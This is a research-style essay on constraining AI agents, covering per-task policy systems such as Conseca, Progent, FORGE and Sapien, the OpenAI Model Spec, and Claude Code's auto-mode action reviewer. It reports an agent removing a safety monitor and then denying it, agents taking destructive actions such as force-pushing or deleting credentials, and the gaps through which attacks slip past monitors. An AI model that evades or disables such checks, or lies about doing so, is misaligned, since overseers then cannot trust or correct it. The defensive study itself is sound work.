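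### When the rules give no ranking

Fixed and adaptive rules alike can demand two things that an agent cannot do together. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, showed what may happen then. They put a small wheeled robot, A, in an arena with a virtual hole 60 centimetres square. Other robots played the part of humans who could not see the hole. Every half second, A simulated about 30 possible actions up to ten seconds ahead, and predicted what each would mean for itself and for the "humans". Its rule had two parts:

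- If the human is equally safe whatever A does, A chooses an action that is safe for itself.
- Otherwise, A chooses the action with the least dangerous outcome for the human, even at some risk to itself.

With one human in the arena, this worked in every run. A left its path, moved in front of the human so that the human turned away from the hole, and then continued to its own destination.

The researchers then added a second human, and both humans headed for the hole from the same distance. The rule did not rank one above the other. A rescued at least one human in 19 of 33 runs (about 58%) and both in 3 runs (9%). It rescued neither in 14 runs. In one of these failures, A detected both dangers and tried to reach both humans at once, and about five seconds later it was too late to rescue either.

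The successes were largely accidental. The robots never started at exactly the same positions or times, so A sometimes detected one danger slightly before the other and went there. It also reassessed the situation from scratch at every step, so it could abandon a choice after it had begun to move.

Winfield and colleagues deliberately left out a tie-break because they thought such a rule should have an ethical basis, not an engineering one. This is an honourable position, but a coin toss would probably have saved more of the humans, and it would have been fair between two identical robots. If one of the robots had stood for a child, a coin toss would have been harder to defend, and the engineers would have needed help from outside engineering.

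The experiment is also evidence against leaving urgent conflicts to negotiation, because nobody can consult the affected parties in five seconds. Someone has to rank the duties beforehand or find an action that satisfies both. For example, when Irene's blood sugar is dangerously low and she has forbidden the robot to tell Paul, the robot can alert the nurse, who already has access to her readings.

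### OpenAI's revision of October 2026

OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave, combines firm limits with considerable judgement. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version on October 29, 2026, organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. Most rules are defaults that developers and users can change. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the company keeps firm limits only where people need protection.

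Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions of the spec and found that the red lines were unchanged and the order of authority was much the same. The new material is mostly about judgement. OpenAI thinks a model that follows only the letter of its instructions fails in situations nobody foresaw. But a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants replaces that person's judgement with its own. OpenAI therefore wants the model to point out, for example, that the user may regret sending an angry email, and then leave the decision to the user.

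Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (2026) describes several of the worked examples. Before booking a business trip to London, the model proposes a budget of at most $4,000 and a 24-hour deadline. It must then keep to these limits, even if exceeding them would benefit the user. The limits adapt to the task at the start and stay fixed while the agent works. In another example, a user tells the model to get a $150 airline fee cancelled by any means, but the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers. The model may not invent a death in the family. It must admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay.

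Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. The airline fee example fits that description. A harder example would involve a conflict between two of the five values, such as between Irene's wish for secrecy and her health.

The Model Spec also works mainly through training, so its firm limits are dispositions rather than runtime constraints. "Firm" describes how high a rule ranks in the document and gives little indication of what would stop a model from breaking it. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the document. Constantin notes that a week before the revision, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

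### Who may change a rule?

Developers have the most power over an agent but know the least about Irene. They are the natural choice to set the floor, but they need oversight too. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) programmed a humanoid robot to help a "human", played by a second robot, choose the correct one of two buttons. When the human headed for the wrong button, the robot waved its arms and pointed to the right one. The researchers then changed the single line of code that scored how desirable each outcome was. One change made the robot ignore the human and take the reward itself, and another made it point the human to the wrong button. A robot that can predict what will help a person can also predict what will harm them, and whoever controls the scoring decides how the robot uses that ability.

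Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that users and support engineers should not have access to a robot's ethics settings. They fear hackers even more, and seriously doubt that safety-critical robots should make explicit ethical decisions. Their warning applies to the server that De Sanctis and colleagues built, which accepts new rules while the robot is working. Their doubt about explicit ethical decisions is less convincing for a care robot. Without an explicit rule about medical data, the robot would still have to answer Paul, and nobody would have a rule to check its answer against.

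The rehabilitation centre, as the operator, knows things the developer cannot, such as which nurse is on duty and what local law requires. It should be able to add limits and supply these facts, but not to drop the requirement for Irene's consent because the staff find it inconvenient.

The user's position is not entirely clear. When Paul makes the request, he is the user, and Irene, whose data it is, becomes a third party. An order of authority ranks the people who give instructions, so it leaves out Irene, who has given none. OpenAI partly covers this gap with defaults. In one of Clubic's examples, the model writes the birthday invitation of a user's friend, Leo, without mentioning that he has recently stopped drinking.

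But OpenAI also moved the rule about controlling side effects from the highest level, root, down to user level, where a user can explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets the change but notes that it may make little difference in practice. It still matters in principle because side effects often fall on other people, so a user who waives the rule may be waiving someone else's protection. Other root-level rules, including one about exposing private personal information, limit the damage.

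A better principle is that people may loosen only the rules that protect themselves. Irene can let Paul see her readings, but Paul can't make that decision for her. Third parties should also be able to object, but not to block everything, because an objection that stopped the robot from calling for help would be dangerous.

An agent may reasonably propose changes to its constraints, since it sees many cases and may notice that a rule fails in some of them. But it should not approve them, because an agent that can approve its own exceptions has no real constraint. Aegis lets the agent propose new ethical weightings, which take effect if three of five validators agree. The validators are also software agents, and no person has to take part in the vote. If their developer built them alike, they could all make the same mistake. OpenAI adds a different, sensible precaution by barring the model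 from delegating a forbidden step to get around a prohibition.

### False context, drift and responsibility

A dishonest person can exploit any exception by lying about the circumstances. If the robot releases Irene's data in an emergency, a stranger can call, claim to be Paul and report an emergency. Two of Clubic's examples involve this kind of false context. In one, a user has authorised the model to pay a supplier's regular invoices below $5,000 without asking, but it must stop if the bank details have changed since the previous month. In the other, the model is applying new security rules from a company's internal wiki and finds an instruction to turn off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrator rights. It should pause and ask, because somebody may have tampered with the page.

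One remedy is to specify which source can confirm that each exception's condition is met. Irene's consent should come from Irene or from the centre's records, never from the caller. If a program writes the policy, designers can also keep untrusted text out of that program's input. Another remedy is to make some rules apply regardless of context, since an agent that wrongly believes it is in a test could do a lot of damage. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI now requires the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real even when the task looks like a simulation or a test, unless explicitly told otherwise.

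Gradual loosening is harder to spot because each step looks reasonable. Suppose a shop lets its agent issue refunds up to a limit and raises that limit by 10% at every review. After eight reviews the limit has more than doubled (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14), although no reviewer approved more than a 10% increase. Reviewers would see the total increase if they compared each new version with the original as well as the previous one.

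It also helps to distinguish an exception to a rule from an amendment of it. In another of Clubic's examples, a user has asked the model to prevent impulsive orders of sweets and later asks for a chocolate fondant. The model asks one question and places the order if the user confirms the exception. The standing rule should stay in force afterward. Irene's robot should likewise treat her tenth yes as a single exception and keep the rule.

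Adaptation can also leave nobody answerable for the result. Suppose Irene's readings reach her employer. Paul asked for more detail, Irene agreed to a summary, a negotiation program drafted the compromise, the centre installed the program and a developer wrote it. None of them decided that the employer should have the data, though all contributed to the disclosure. Autili and colleagues want the system to record the preferences, constraints and circumstances behind each adaptation. Such a record would show how the disclosure came about, but not who should answer for it. Vanderelst and Winfield rightly insist that responsibility must always lie with human beings, but that principle does not determine which people are responsible.

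The centre could require a named person to approve every change that loosens a rule. If no one there is willing to approve automatic disclosures to Paul, the robot should keep asking Irene.

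## Can constraints be written afresh for each task?

A care robot does a few known jobs, so experts can write its rules before it starts work, but a general-purpose assistant needs different limits for different requests. Asking the user to confirm each action works poorly, because people tire of the prompts and approve more than they should.

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) proposes Conseca, a system that generates a contextual policy for every request. Ordinary code then enforces the policy, so no model has to review individual actions.

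### How Conseca works

Conseca takes three steps:

1. The user makes a request. A language model separate from the agent reads it, together with the descriptions of the available tools, and writes a policy.
2. The agent proposes a tool call.
3. A reference monitor allows or blocks the call according to the policy.

For each tool, the policy states whether the agent may use it, what conditions the arguments of a call (such as an email's recipient and subject) must meet, and why. In one example, Alice asks her agent to find unread work emails and respond to the urgent ones. The policy lets the agent send email from Alice to addresses at her company, provided the subject contains the word "urgent". It forbids deletion because the request doesn't require it. The developer can have Alice approve the policy before the agent starts, or log it for a later audit.

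Step 3 uses no language model, so text planted in an email cannot override it. A hijacked agent may propose to forward Alice's inbox to a stranger, but the stranger's address does not match the policy.

Such a policy would probably also have protected Emily's emails, even though no attacker was involved. She had asked only for suggestions, so a policy based on her request should have let the agent read her inbox but not change it.

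### Why the policy writer does not read the inbox

The code enforces whatever policy it receives, so an attacker who can change the policy can get a harmful action allowed. Suppose the model that writes the policy also read Alice's inbox, and an attacker had sent an email claiming that Alice wants her invoices forwarded to a certain address. The model might add that permission, and the code would then allow the theft. Conseca therefore does not show this model anything the agent gathers during the task, except material the developer has marked as trusted.

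The drawback is that the model writes rules for an inbox it cannot access. Developers can reduce this problem by treating more data as trusted and giving it to the model. In their prototype, Tsai and Bagdasarian trusted email addresses, email categories, and the names of files and folders. A model given the address of Alice's team can limit the agent to that address instead of allowing every address at the company. But even an email address can be long enough to contain an instruction, so each additional type of trusted data adds some risk.

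In *Sapien*, a later system that Tsai and Bagdasarian helped to develop, one language model writes the policy that restrains another. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give two reasons why this isn't circular. The policy writer never reads the text that attackers control, and it has one well-defined job, whereas the agent works through many steps and can drift from its goal. These are good reasons to expect fewer errors from the policy writer, but it can still misunderstand the request.

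Tsai and Bagdasarian tested the prototype on 20 office tasks, five times each. The agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks with no policy, 12.0 with Conseca, 12.2 with a fixed policy that allowed everything except deletion, and none with a fixed policy that forbade all changes. The researchers then planted an email in which an employee asked for all emails about urgent security vulnerabilities to be forwarded. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort the inbox. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, in which the user had told the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails.

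This was a small test with invented data and a single attack, so it is evidence that the idea can work, but not of how well it works. Google has since built a version into Gemini CLI, its command-line agent. The feature is off by default, according to a copy of the documentation on Mintlify.

Conseca checks each call independently of earlier ones. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that a hijacked agent could therefore reach a harmful goal through a series of calls that each look harmless. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge this, giving the example of an agent that floods an inbox with emails that would each be harmless alone. Limiting the number of emails would require a more expressive policy language.

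### From lists of tools to rules with a memory

The simplest policy language is an allow-list of tools. For Alice's request, the list might contain "read email" and "send email", which would let the agent send anything to anyone.

Limits on a tool call's arguments are more precise. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system whose rules can, for example, allow the agent to post Slack messages only to one person. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows, and a rule that forbids a call overrides one that allows it.

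Like Conseca, Progent has a model write the first policy from the request alone, but Progent can also revise the policy as the agent learns more. Suppose a user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in a certain email. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The agent then finds that it has to summarize recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack account, so it needs more tools. A model has to read what the agent found in order to propose the revision, and that material might include an attack.

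Progent handles this risk by comparing the old and new policies with a solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true. If the new policy allows only calls that the old one already allowed, it takes effect immediately. If it would allow any other call, a person has to approve it. An attack that manipulates the model therefore cannot extend the agent's permissions without approval, although it might still fool the person who approves the extension.

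Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in everyday office, travel and banking tasks. Without a defence, 39.9% of the attacks succeeded against an agent based on GPT-4o, now an old model. The first policy alone reduced this to 2.5%. Revisions reduced it to 1.0%, even though every extension was approved automatically. With a human reviewer, it fell to zero. Most of the protection came from the policy written before the agent had read anything. Only 6% of the revisions were extensions, so a reviewer would have had little to do.

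Some conditions can't be checked by comparing arguments alone. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) lets people write rules with a trigger, a check and a response, similar to SLEEC rules. In its example, a user asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob, the user's son. The trigger is any transfer, the check is whether the recipient is outside the family, and the response is to ask the user for confirmation. The transfer to the son goes through, but one to a new colleague called Bob would have to wait for the user's confirmation. A rule can also stop the agent, run a prescribed action, or have the model reconsider.

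The check can be any small program, so it can express conditions such as "the robot is about to pour water on something that must not get wet". With hand-written rules, an agent controlling a robot carried out no hazardous tasks in any of ten categories, and its success rate on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model write rules for this agent. About 96% of what those rules flagged was hazardous, but the rules missed 29% of the hazards.

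An AgentSpec check can examine the agent's earlier steps if its author programs it to. FORGE makes those steps the basis of its rules. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, describe an agent that reads a document from an outside vendor, then an internal secret file, and then tries to email someone outside the company. Each step could be legitimate on its own. FORGE records which events may have influenced which later ones, and applies rules such as these:

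- An event is tainted if it is untrusted input, or if it depends on a tainted event.
- An event carries a secret if it is sensitive input, or if it depends on an event that carries a secret.
- Block any message to an outsider that is tainted and carries a secret.

The first two rules refer to themselves, so they follow the influence through any number of steps, such as from the vendor's document to a summary and then to the email. In a test of a similar scenario, an agent with only a written instruction against leaks sent the secret in all five trials, but it never did so with FORGE.

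However, rules about influence can block a lot of legitimate work. Palumbo and colleagues compared two sets of rules on AgentDojo. In both cases, the agent was reminded of the user's request after each batch of tool results. The stricter set blocked consequential actions once the agent had untrusted material in its context. It reduced the attack success rate from 14.1% to 0.6%, but the share of tasks the agent completed without an attack fell from 83.7% to 33.2%. The other set checked where each argument in a tool call came from. With it, 0.9% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 62.5% of tasks without an attack.

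FORGE's policy is also fixed before the agent starts, and Palumbo and colleagues call verified policies for individual tasks an open problem. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) fixes general rules in advance and uses each user's request only to determine which tools and resources the agent needs. A model drafts the rules from tool descriptions, ordinary tasks and past failures. A solver then searches for any combination of circumstances in which the rules would violate a stated safety requirement. Once it finds none, administrators confirm the rules and the system freezes them. While the agent works, a model fills in a short multiple-choice form, with questions such as whether an argument came from an untrusted source, and code makes the decision. With this design, an attacker cannot change the rules, but the model could still choose the wrong answer.

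In Sapien, a model writes a new policy for each task, as in Conseca, and the rules can depend on earlier steps, as in FORGE.

### The refund

Tiffany and colleagues illustrate the difference this makes with the request "refund the person who sent me money last week". The agent needs one tool that lists transactions and one that sends money. An allow-list can block every other tool, but it has to permit sending money and cannot limit the recipient or the amount.

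Limits on arguments are not enough on their own, because the policy writer sees only the request, and the name and amount needed to set those limits are in the transaction history. Progent could narrow the policy after the agent has read the history, but a model would have to extract the details from data that an attacker may have influenced.

Sapien instead writes a rule about the data before anyone has seen it. In its notation, the policy could look like this:

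```
list_transactions@history .
send_money(recipient=PREDICATE(sent_money_last_week),
           amount=PREDICATE(amount_received_last_week))
```

The dot means "and then", so the agent must list the transactions before it can send money. "@history" stores the result of the first call. The two predicates are short programs, also written in advance, that look up the proposed recipient and amount in the stored result. Malicious text in the transaction history may fool the agent, but it cannot alter these programs.

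Suppose Mira sent the user $40 last Tuesday and Ben sent $900 last Friday. The user has forgotten about Ben and means Mira. The table shows how each policy would handle calls by a hijacked or careless agent.

| Proposed call | Allow-list | Sapien policy |
|---|---|---|
| Email the bank statement to a stranger | Blocked | Blocked |
| Send money before listing the transactions | Allowed | Blocked |
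| Send $900 to an account that sent nothing last week | Allowed | Blocked |
| Send Mira $40 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Send Mira $40 a second time | Allowed | Blocked |
| Send Ben $900 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Send Mira $900 | Allowed | Allowed |

Sapien's policy prevents the worst outcome, in which the money goes to a stranger. It still lets the agent refund Ben, because the request matches both him and Mira. It also lets Mira receive Ben's $900, because the policy as written checks the recipient and the amount separately. Neither policy can make the agent refund anyone. Sapien blocks unauthorised calls, but it doesn't prevent an agent from stopping early.

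### Order, delegation and meaning

A policy that prescribed one exact sequence of steps would break many tasks, since an agent can often do the steps in several orders. Sapien's language therefore also has symbols for a choice between steps, for repetition, and for subtasks whose steps may interleave. To enforce such a policy, Sapien tracks every way the agent's steps so far could fit it.

Suppose a user asks an agent to forward an invoice from a company called Acme to the accounts department and to answer a question from Bob. Both subtasks begin with a search of the inbox. When the agent searches for "Bob", the search could formally belong to either subtask, so Sapien keeps both possibilities open. It does the same after the agent's second search, for "Acme". The agent then proposes to forward a message. The policy requires the message to be an Acme invoice found by the forwarding subtask's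 search, which is true only if the "Acme" search belongs to that subtask, so Sapien discards the other possibility. The agent may now reply only to a message that the search for "Bob" returned.

Some requests, such as "Do the tasks on my TODO list" followed by a web address, don't specify the work up front. Conseca has to predict what the list will require. Sapien lets the agent fetch the page and leaves part of the policy blank. The policy writer then reads the page and fills in rules for the listed tasks.

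This looks like a breach of the isolation the design depends on. Tiffany and colleagues reply that the user has delegated the instructions to the page, as if its text were part of the request. Anyone who can edit the list can also just add a task, so they don't need a sophisticated attack. This is a fair defence when only the user can edit the list, but it is weaker for a shared document, where the user may not have meant to trust everyone with access.

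Code also cannot easily check conditions about meaning. If the user asks the agent to email Alice a summary of some notes, code can check that the agent read the notes and that the email goes to Alice, but not that the summary is faithful. Sapien can ask a language model whether it is, yes or no, giving the model only the notes and the proposed email. An instruction planted in the notes might cause a wrong answer. But the answer can only block a call that the other rules allow, so a wrong answer cannot cause the email to go to anyone but Alice.

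### Sapien's results

Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien on two benchmarks, with four models from Google and Anthropic. AgentDojo has 97 short tasks in simulated office, Slack, travel and banking environments, and most take no more than five rounds of tool calls. Toolathlon, which Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) introduced in *The Tool Decathlon*, is closer to real office work. Its 108 tasks involve 32 applications and 604 tools, and take about 20 rounds on average. In one task, the agent collects students' homework from an inbox, runs each program and enters the grades in a course system.

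Tiffany and colleagues assumed that the attacker already controls the agent completely, and asked whether the policy allows any sequence of calls that achieves the attacker's goal. Most tests of this kind plant an instruction and count how often the agent obeys it, but that result depends partly on how well the model resists, which would hide the effect of the policy. Tiffany and colleagues also assumed that every yes-or-no question to a model gets the answer the attacker wants. If attacker-controlled text could influence how a gap in the policy was filled, they counted everything in that gap as allowed.

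To decide each case, they first checked whether the policy blocked a tool the attack needed. If it didn't, they tried a known attack, if the benchmark supplied one, and then had a model search for a way around the policy. They decided the remaining cases by hand.

| | Allow-list | Sapien |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, 949 attacks, four models | 82.7–86.8% ruled out | 93.2–95.2% ruled out |
| Toolathlon, 212 attacks, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32.4% ruled out | 64.6% ruled out |

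These figures are not comparable with Progent's 1.0%, which measured how often a real agent carried out an attack. An agent protected by Sapien would do better than the table shows, because the model itself would resist some attacks.

The allow-list does well on AgentDojo largely because many of the benchmark's attacks need a tool that the user's task does not. Toolathlon came without attacks, so the researchers wrote their own, targeting the tools and data that each task requires. In a task that compiles interview feedback, for example, the attacker wants to change a candidate's rejection to a "strong hire". An allow-list can hardly prevent this, because the agent has to write the file anyway. Sapien's lead is therefore larger on Toolathlon, but more than a third of the attacks remain possible. The other three models were tested on only 20 of the Toolathlon tasks, with 40 attacks each, and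 Sapien ruled out 62.5% to 85.0% of those attacks, depending on the model.

On AgentDojo, agents using Sapien completed one to five fewer of the 97 tasks than they did without a policy, and on the full Toolathlon set their success rate stayed within 4% of the unrestricted agent's. The allow-list did worse than Sapien on Toolathlon. With an allow-list, the policy writer must either permit a sensitive tool for every purpose or withhold it, and it often withholds one that the task turns out to need. In one AgentDojo task, the user asked the agent to carry out an emailed to-do list, which called for a reply. The allow-list had blocked sending email because of the risk of leaks, so the task failed. Sapien waited for the list and then permitted a reply only to the person who sent it.

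The main drawback is the added time. Toolathlon tasks took 679 seconds on average with Sapien, 24% longer than the 548 seconds they took without any policy. Writing the policy took 148 of the 679 seconds, while checking a call against the coded rules took less than a thousandth of a second. The agent also sees its policy, which seems to work as a rough plan and offset some of the delay. On tasks that succeeded both with and without Sapien, the agent needed about 20% fewer steps with it. Short tasks offer no such savings, and the average AgentDojo task took 66–144 seconds with Sapien, depending on the model, compared with 12–62 without.

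### What still gets through

Of the attacks that Sapien could not rule out, 82% on AgentDojo and 84% on Toolathlon depend on the meaning of a text. A policy can ensure that the agent writes its interview summary to the right file, but code cannot check whether the summary is honest. The worst-case method is strict here, because it treats all of Sapien's questions to a model as useless. Some of these attacks need no tool, so checks on tool calls cannot prevent them. On AgentDojo, 36% of the successful attacks had the same goal of making the agent include a certain sentence in its final answer.

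In other cases, the policy was looser than it needed to be. These cases make up 16% of the remaining attacks on Toolathlon, where a policy often named the right folder but not the exact file, so a hijacked agent could alter other files in the folder. Better policy writers should reduce this share. On AgentDojo, 16% of the remaining attacks exploited read-only tools, which Sapien often leaves unrestricted because a tighter rule might stop the agent from finding what it needs.

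Vague requests are harder to fix. If the user says "handle my inbox", almost any action on the inbox fits the request. If the user says "reply to Bob" and two people called Bob have written, the policy permits a reply to either, and one of them may be an attacker. Tiffany and colleagues suggest that Sapien could detect such requests and ask the user to clarify, but it does not yet do this.

Real requests are often vague, and Li and colleagues deliberately wrote Toolathlon's tasks that way. One task asks the agent to update the candidate information on a recruitment page from a set of CVs, without specifying the format or where to find out which positions are still open. The agent can find both answers in the existing records, but the policy writer never sees those records because it is isolated to protect the policy from attackers. It therefore lacks the information it needs to interpret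 the request.

For the same reason, the policy writer sometimes guesses wrongly about the data and blocks legitimate work. One policy required the hotel name "London Luxury Hotel", as in the user's request, but the database listed it as "London Luxury". In another case, the user asked to change a "standing order" for rent, and a model rejected the change because the bank's records listed a one-time payment. Alice's policy from Conseca would also block a legitimate reply to an urgent email with the subject "Server down".

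An agent can sometimes recover from such errors. On Toolathlon, it found an acceptable alternative within one retry for 84% of the blocked actions. On AgentDojo, it followed only 31% of the blocked calls with a call that the policy allowed, and 11 of the 20 affected tasks failed. Most of these blocks stopped the main action of the task, such as changing a payment, which the agent had no other way to do.

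An alternative is to show the agent its rules without enforcing them. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) tested something close to this. Their agents worked through a project plan in which some steps were finished, cancelled or not yet possible. Given only the conversation, one large model completed 38% of the projects without a mistake. This rose to 55% with an accurate checklist, 84% with explicit instructions at each turn, and 98% with a gate that refused wrong steps. Enforcement lost most of its advantage over instructions when the model reasoned before each turn. In another test, the gate had to infer from free text whether a step was due and was often wrong, and a smaller model did worse with it than with no help. So enforcement is worth having when code can reliably determine what is allowed, as with the refund, but it can do harm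 when the gate's decisions are guesswork.

The design of an agent's tools also affects how well rules can constrain it. A call to a tool that sends money includes the recipient and the amount, so a rule can check both. A tool that runs any program the agent writes takes only the program as an argument, and a simple rule cannot determine everything the program will do. Tiffany and colleagues barred all the agents in their Toolathlon tests from using the general tool for running Python code, and required Sapien's policies to specify which terminal commands were allowed. Their results therefore apply to agents with mostly narrow tools and would be a poor guide to a programming agent that does nearly everything through the command line. Developers can help by replacing one broad tool with several narrow ones, though this takes work and leaves the agent less able to improvise.

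### Whose request is it?

Even a perfect contextual policy would enforce only what the user asked for. Tiffany and colleagues say that Sapien does not judge the request itself. If a user asks for a scam email, or names the wrong file for deletion, the policy permits the action. They rely on the model's training and content filters to handle harmful requests. A separate check could ask for confirmation before large or irreversible actions, because the amount of risk a user will accept cannot be inferred from the request alone.

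Contextual policies therefore enforce only what the user has authorised. A policy written from the manager's request to delete the workers' complaints would permit that deletion. It might even make the agent more reliable at the task by protecting other files.

Likewise, a policy written from Paul's request for Irene's blood-sugar readings would allow the care robot to send them to him. The policy could limit the robot to sending only this week's readings, only to Paul's number, and only once. But it would not require Irene's consent, because Paul did not mention it.

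Progent partly solves this by letting an organisation add standing rules, which it checks before the policy for the task. No policy for a task can permit what the standing rules forbid. The rehabilitation centre could add a standing rule that requires Irene's consent, and have the robot look up her consent in the centre's own records. Somebody at the centre would still have to think of that rule and write it before Paul calls.

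## Can a model approve each action in place of a person?

A programming agent does nearly everything through a command line, where rules written in advance work poorly. Instead, the harness usually shows the user each risky command and waits for approval. This is a good check as long as the user reads the commands, because the user knows the task and whose files are at stake.

### Why people stop reading the prompts

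Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% it reported in March. Most commands are harmless and a careful reader would approve most of them too, so this rate doesn't prove carelessness. The ways users avoid the prompts are more telling. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Some of these rules allow every command, and many more allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts turned off. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had rules allowing any Python program.

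Many developers who carefully review an agent's code still approve some of its actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about seven kinds of agent action, such as reading secret files or running destructive commands. Overall, 64% often approved at least one kind without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. The figure was 70% among developers who had heard of a security incident or a worrying practice involving agents, compared with 43% among the rest. This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both what they hear and what they approve.

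Many approval prompts are also hard to judge. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on a browser game with 40,000 plays. Some commands in the game were ambiguous because their risk depended on the player's own computer. For example, reading a settings file is usually harmless, but it exposes credentials if the owner stores them there.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, advises against treating a user's repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may only reflect fatigue. A harness that learned from approvals given out of fatigue would keep applying those decisions to later actions.

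### How auto mode reviews an action

An action reviewer is a model that decides, before an action runs, whether to allow or block it. Claude Code's reviewer is part of a setting called auto mode. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan now start in auto mode by default.

Anthropic divides tool calls into three groups:

- Calls that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, run without review.
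- Changes to files inside the project folder also run without review. Anthropic's reason is that users can inspect them through version control, software that keeps earlier versions of a project.
- Everything else goes to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project folder.

Users' narrow rules, such as one that allows a code formatter, still apply before the review. Auto mode suspends blanket rules, which would otherwise let the most dangerous commands skip the review.

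The review has up to two stages. In the first, the model gives a single yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. Most actions pass and run immediately. If the first stage flags an action, the model reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step before it decides. This saves time and money because only flagged actions need the slower review.

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's explanations because they could persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision, for instance by arguing that the user had implicitly agreed. It also removes tool results, where planted instructions usually appear. When Anthropic included the explanations and tool results, the reviewer did worse on overeager actions. When the reviewer received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had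 plainly asked for.

Under this design, the reviewer lacks some of the facts it needs. If the agent cancels a job called "abc123" that the user never named, the reviewer can't determine whether the agent found the name in a list or made it up. Anthropic has since added checks to the harness that supply some of these facts, such as whether code is about to go to a public or a private destination and whether a command might discard unsaved work.

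The reviewer checks the action against more than twenty rules written in ordinary prose. They cover irreversible destruction, data leaks, weakened security, reliance on untrusted material, and interference with other people's work. An organisation can add rules and list the servers it trusts, which makes the constraint adaptive.

A separate filter scans tool results for prompt injection and warns the agent about suspicious text. When an agent gives part of its task to a second agent, the reviewer first checks the assignment, because the second agent will treat it as a user's request. The reviewer also checks the second agent's actions before the results go back to the first agent.

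### After a block

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way and not to work around the block. In one case inside Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The reviewer blocked this, and the agent asked the user what to do.

An agent can usually recover from a mistaken block with one retry, but retries could also give a determined agent several chances to find a harmful action that passes. Claude Code limits these chances by going back to asking the user about each action after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If it is running without a user, the harness ends the run.

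Users can overrule the reviewer in most cases. Anthropic's documentation describes a list of recent denials from which the user can let the agent retry a blocked action. Repeated blocks on the same destination usually mean that nobody has configured the reviewer to trust it.

### What the March 2026 rates mean

A reviewer's false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks, and its false-negative rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through. In March 2026, Anthropic measured a false-positive rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents. The false-negative rate was 17% on 52 real overeager actions and 5.7% on 1,000 invented attempts to send data where it should not go.

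Suppose a company's agents attempt 10,000 harmless actions and 10 dangerous ones. The table applies the measured rates for real actions to this case.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, of 10,000 | 850 | 40 |
| Dangerous actions let through, of 10 | 0.7 | 1.7 |

The second stage removes 810 mistaken blocks and lets through, on average, one more dangerous action. That is probably a good trade for ordinary programming, where users would go back to switching off the checks if they faced 850 needless interruptions, but it would be a bad one if the extra action deleted a hospital's records.

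Even with both stages, about five in six blocks would be mistakes (40 of 48), because harmless actions are much more common than dangerous ones. If the misses are independent, the chance of stopping all ten dangerous actions is about 16% (0.83¹⁰).

The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it comes from only 52 cases, of which the reviewer missed 9. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%, so the reviewer could miss one to three of every ten dangerous actions on average. The interval doesn't account for how Anthropic collected the cases. All 52 came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later, so the set contains no dangerous action that everyone overlooked. Anthropic also used this set to tune the first stage, so the reviewer may do worse on new cases.

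### Mistaking a request for consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly identified the danger but mistook something the user had said for consent. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, and the agent tried to force-push, which overwrites the code's shared history. The request was related to force-pushing but did not mention it. In other cases, the user had approved something similar earlier. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions, but every change made the reviewer worse overall.

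A test by Qu and colleagues shows the difficulty. They gave Claude Code a casual request to clean up a folder containing two junk files, two project files, and an old-looking file with the only copy of some production credentials. The agent deleted all five. The user had asked for a clean-up, so a reviewer would have to decide which deletions the request covered. If it received only the request and the file names, it could not know that the credentials had no other copy.

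Anthropic's current rules deal with consent in layers:

- Hard denials apply whatever the user says. The built-in one covers sending data to places where it should not go.
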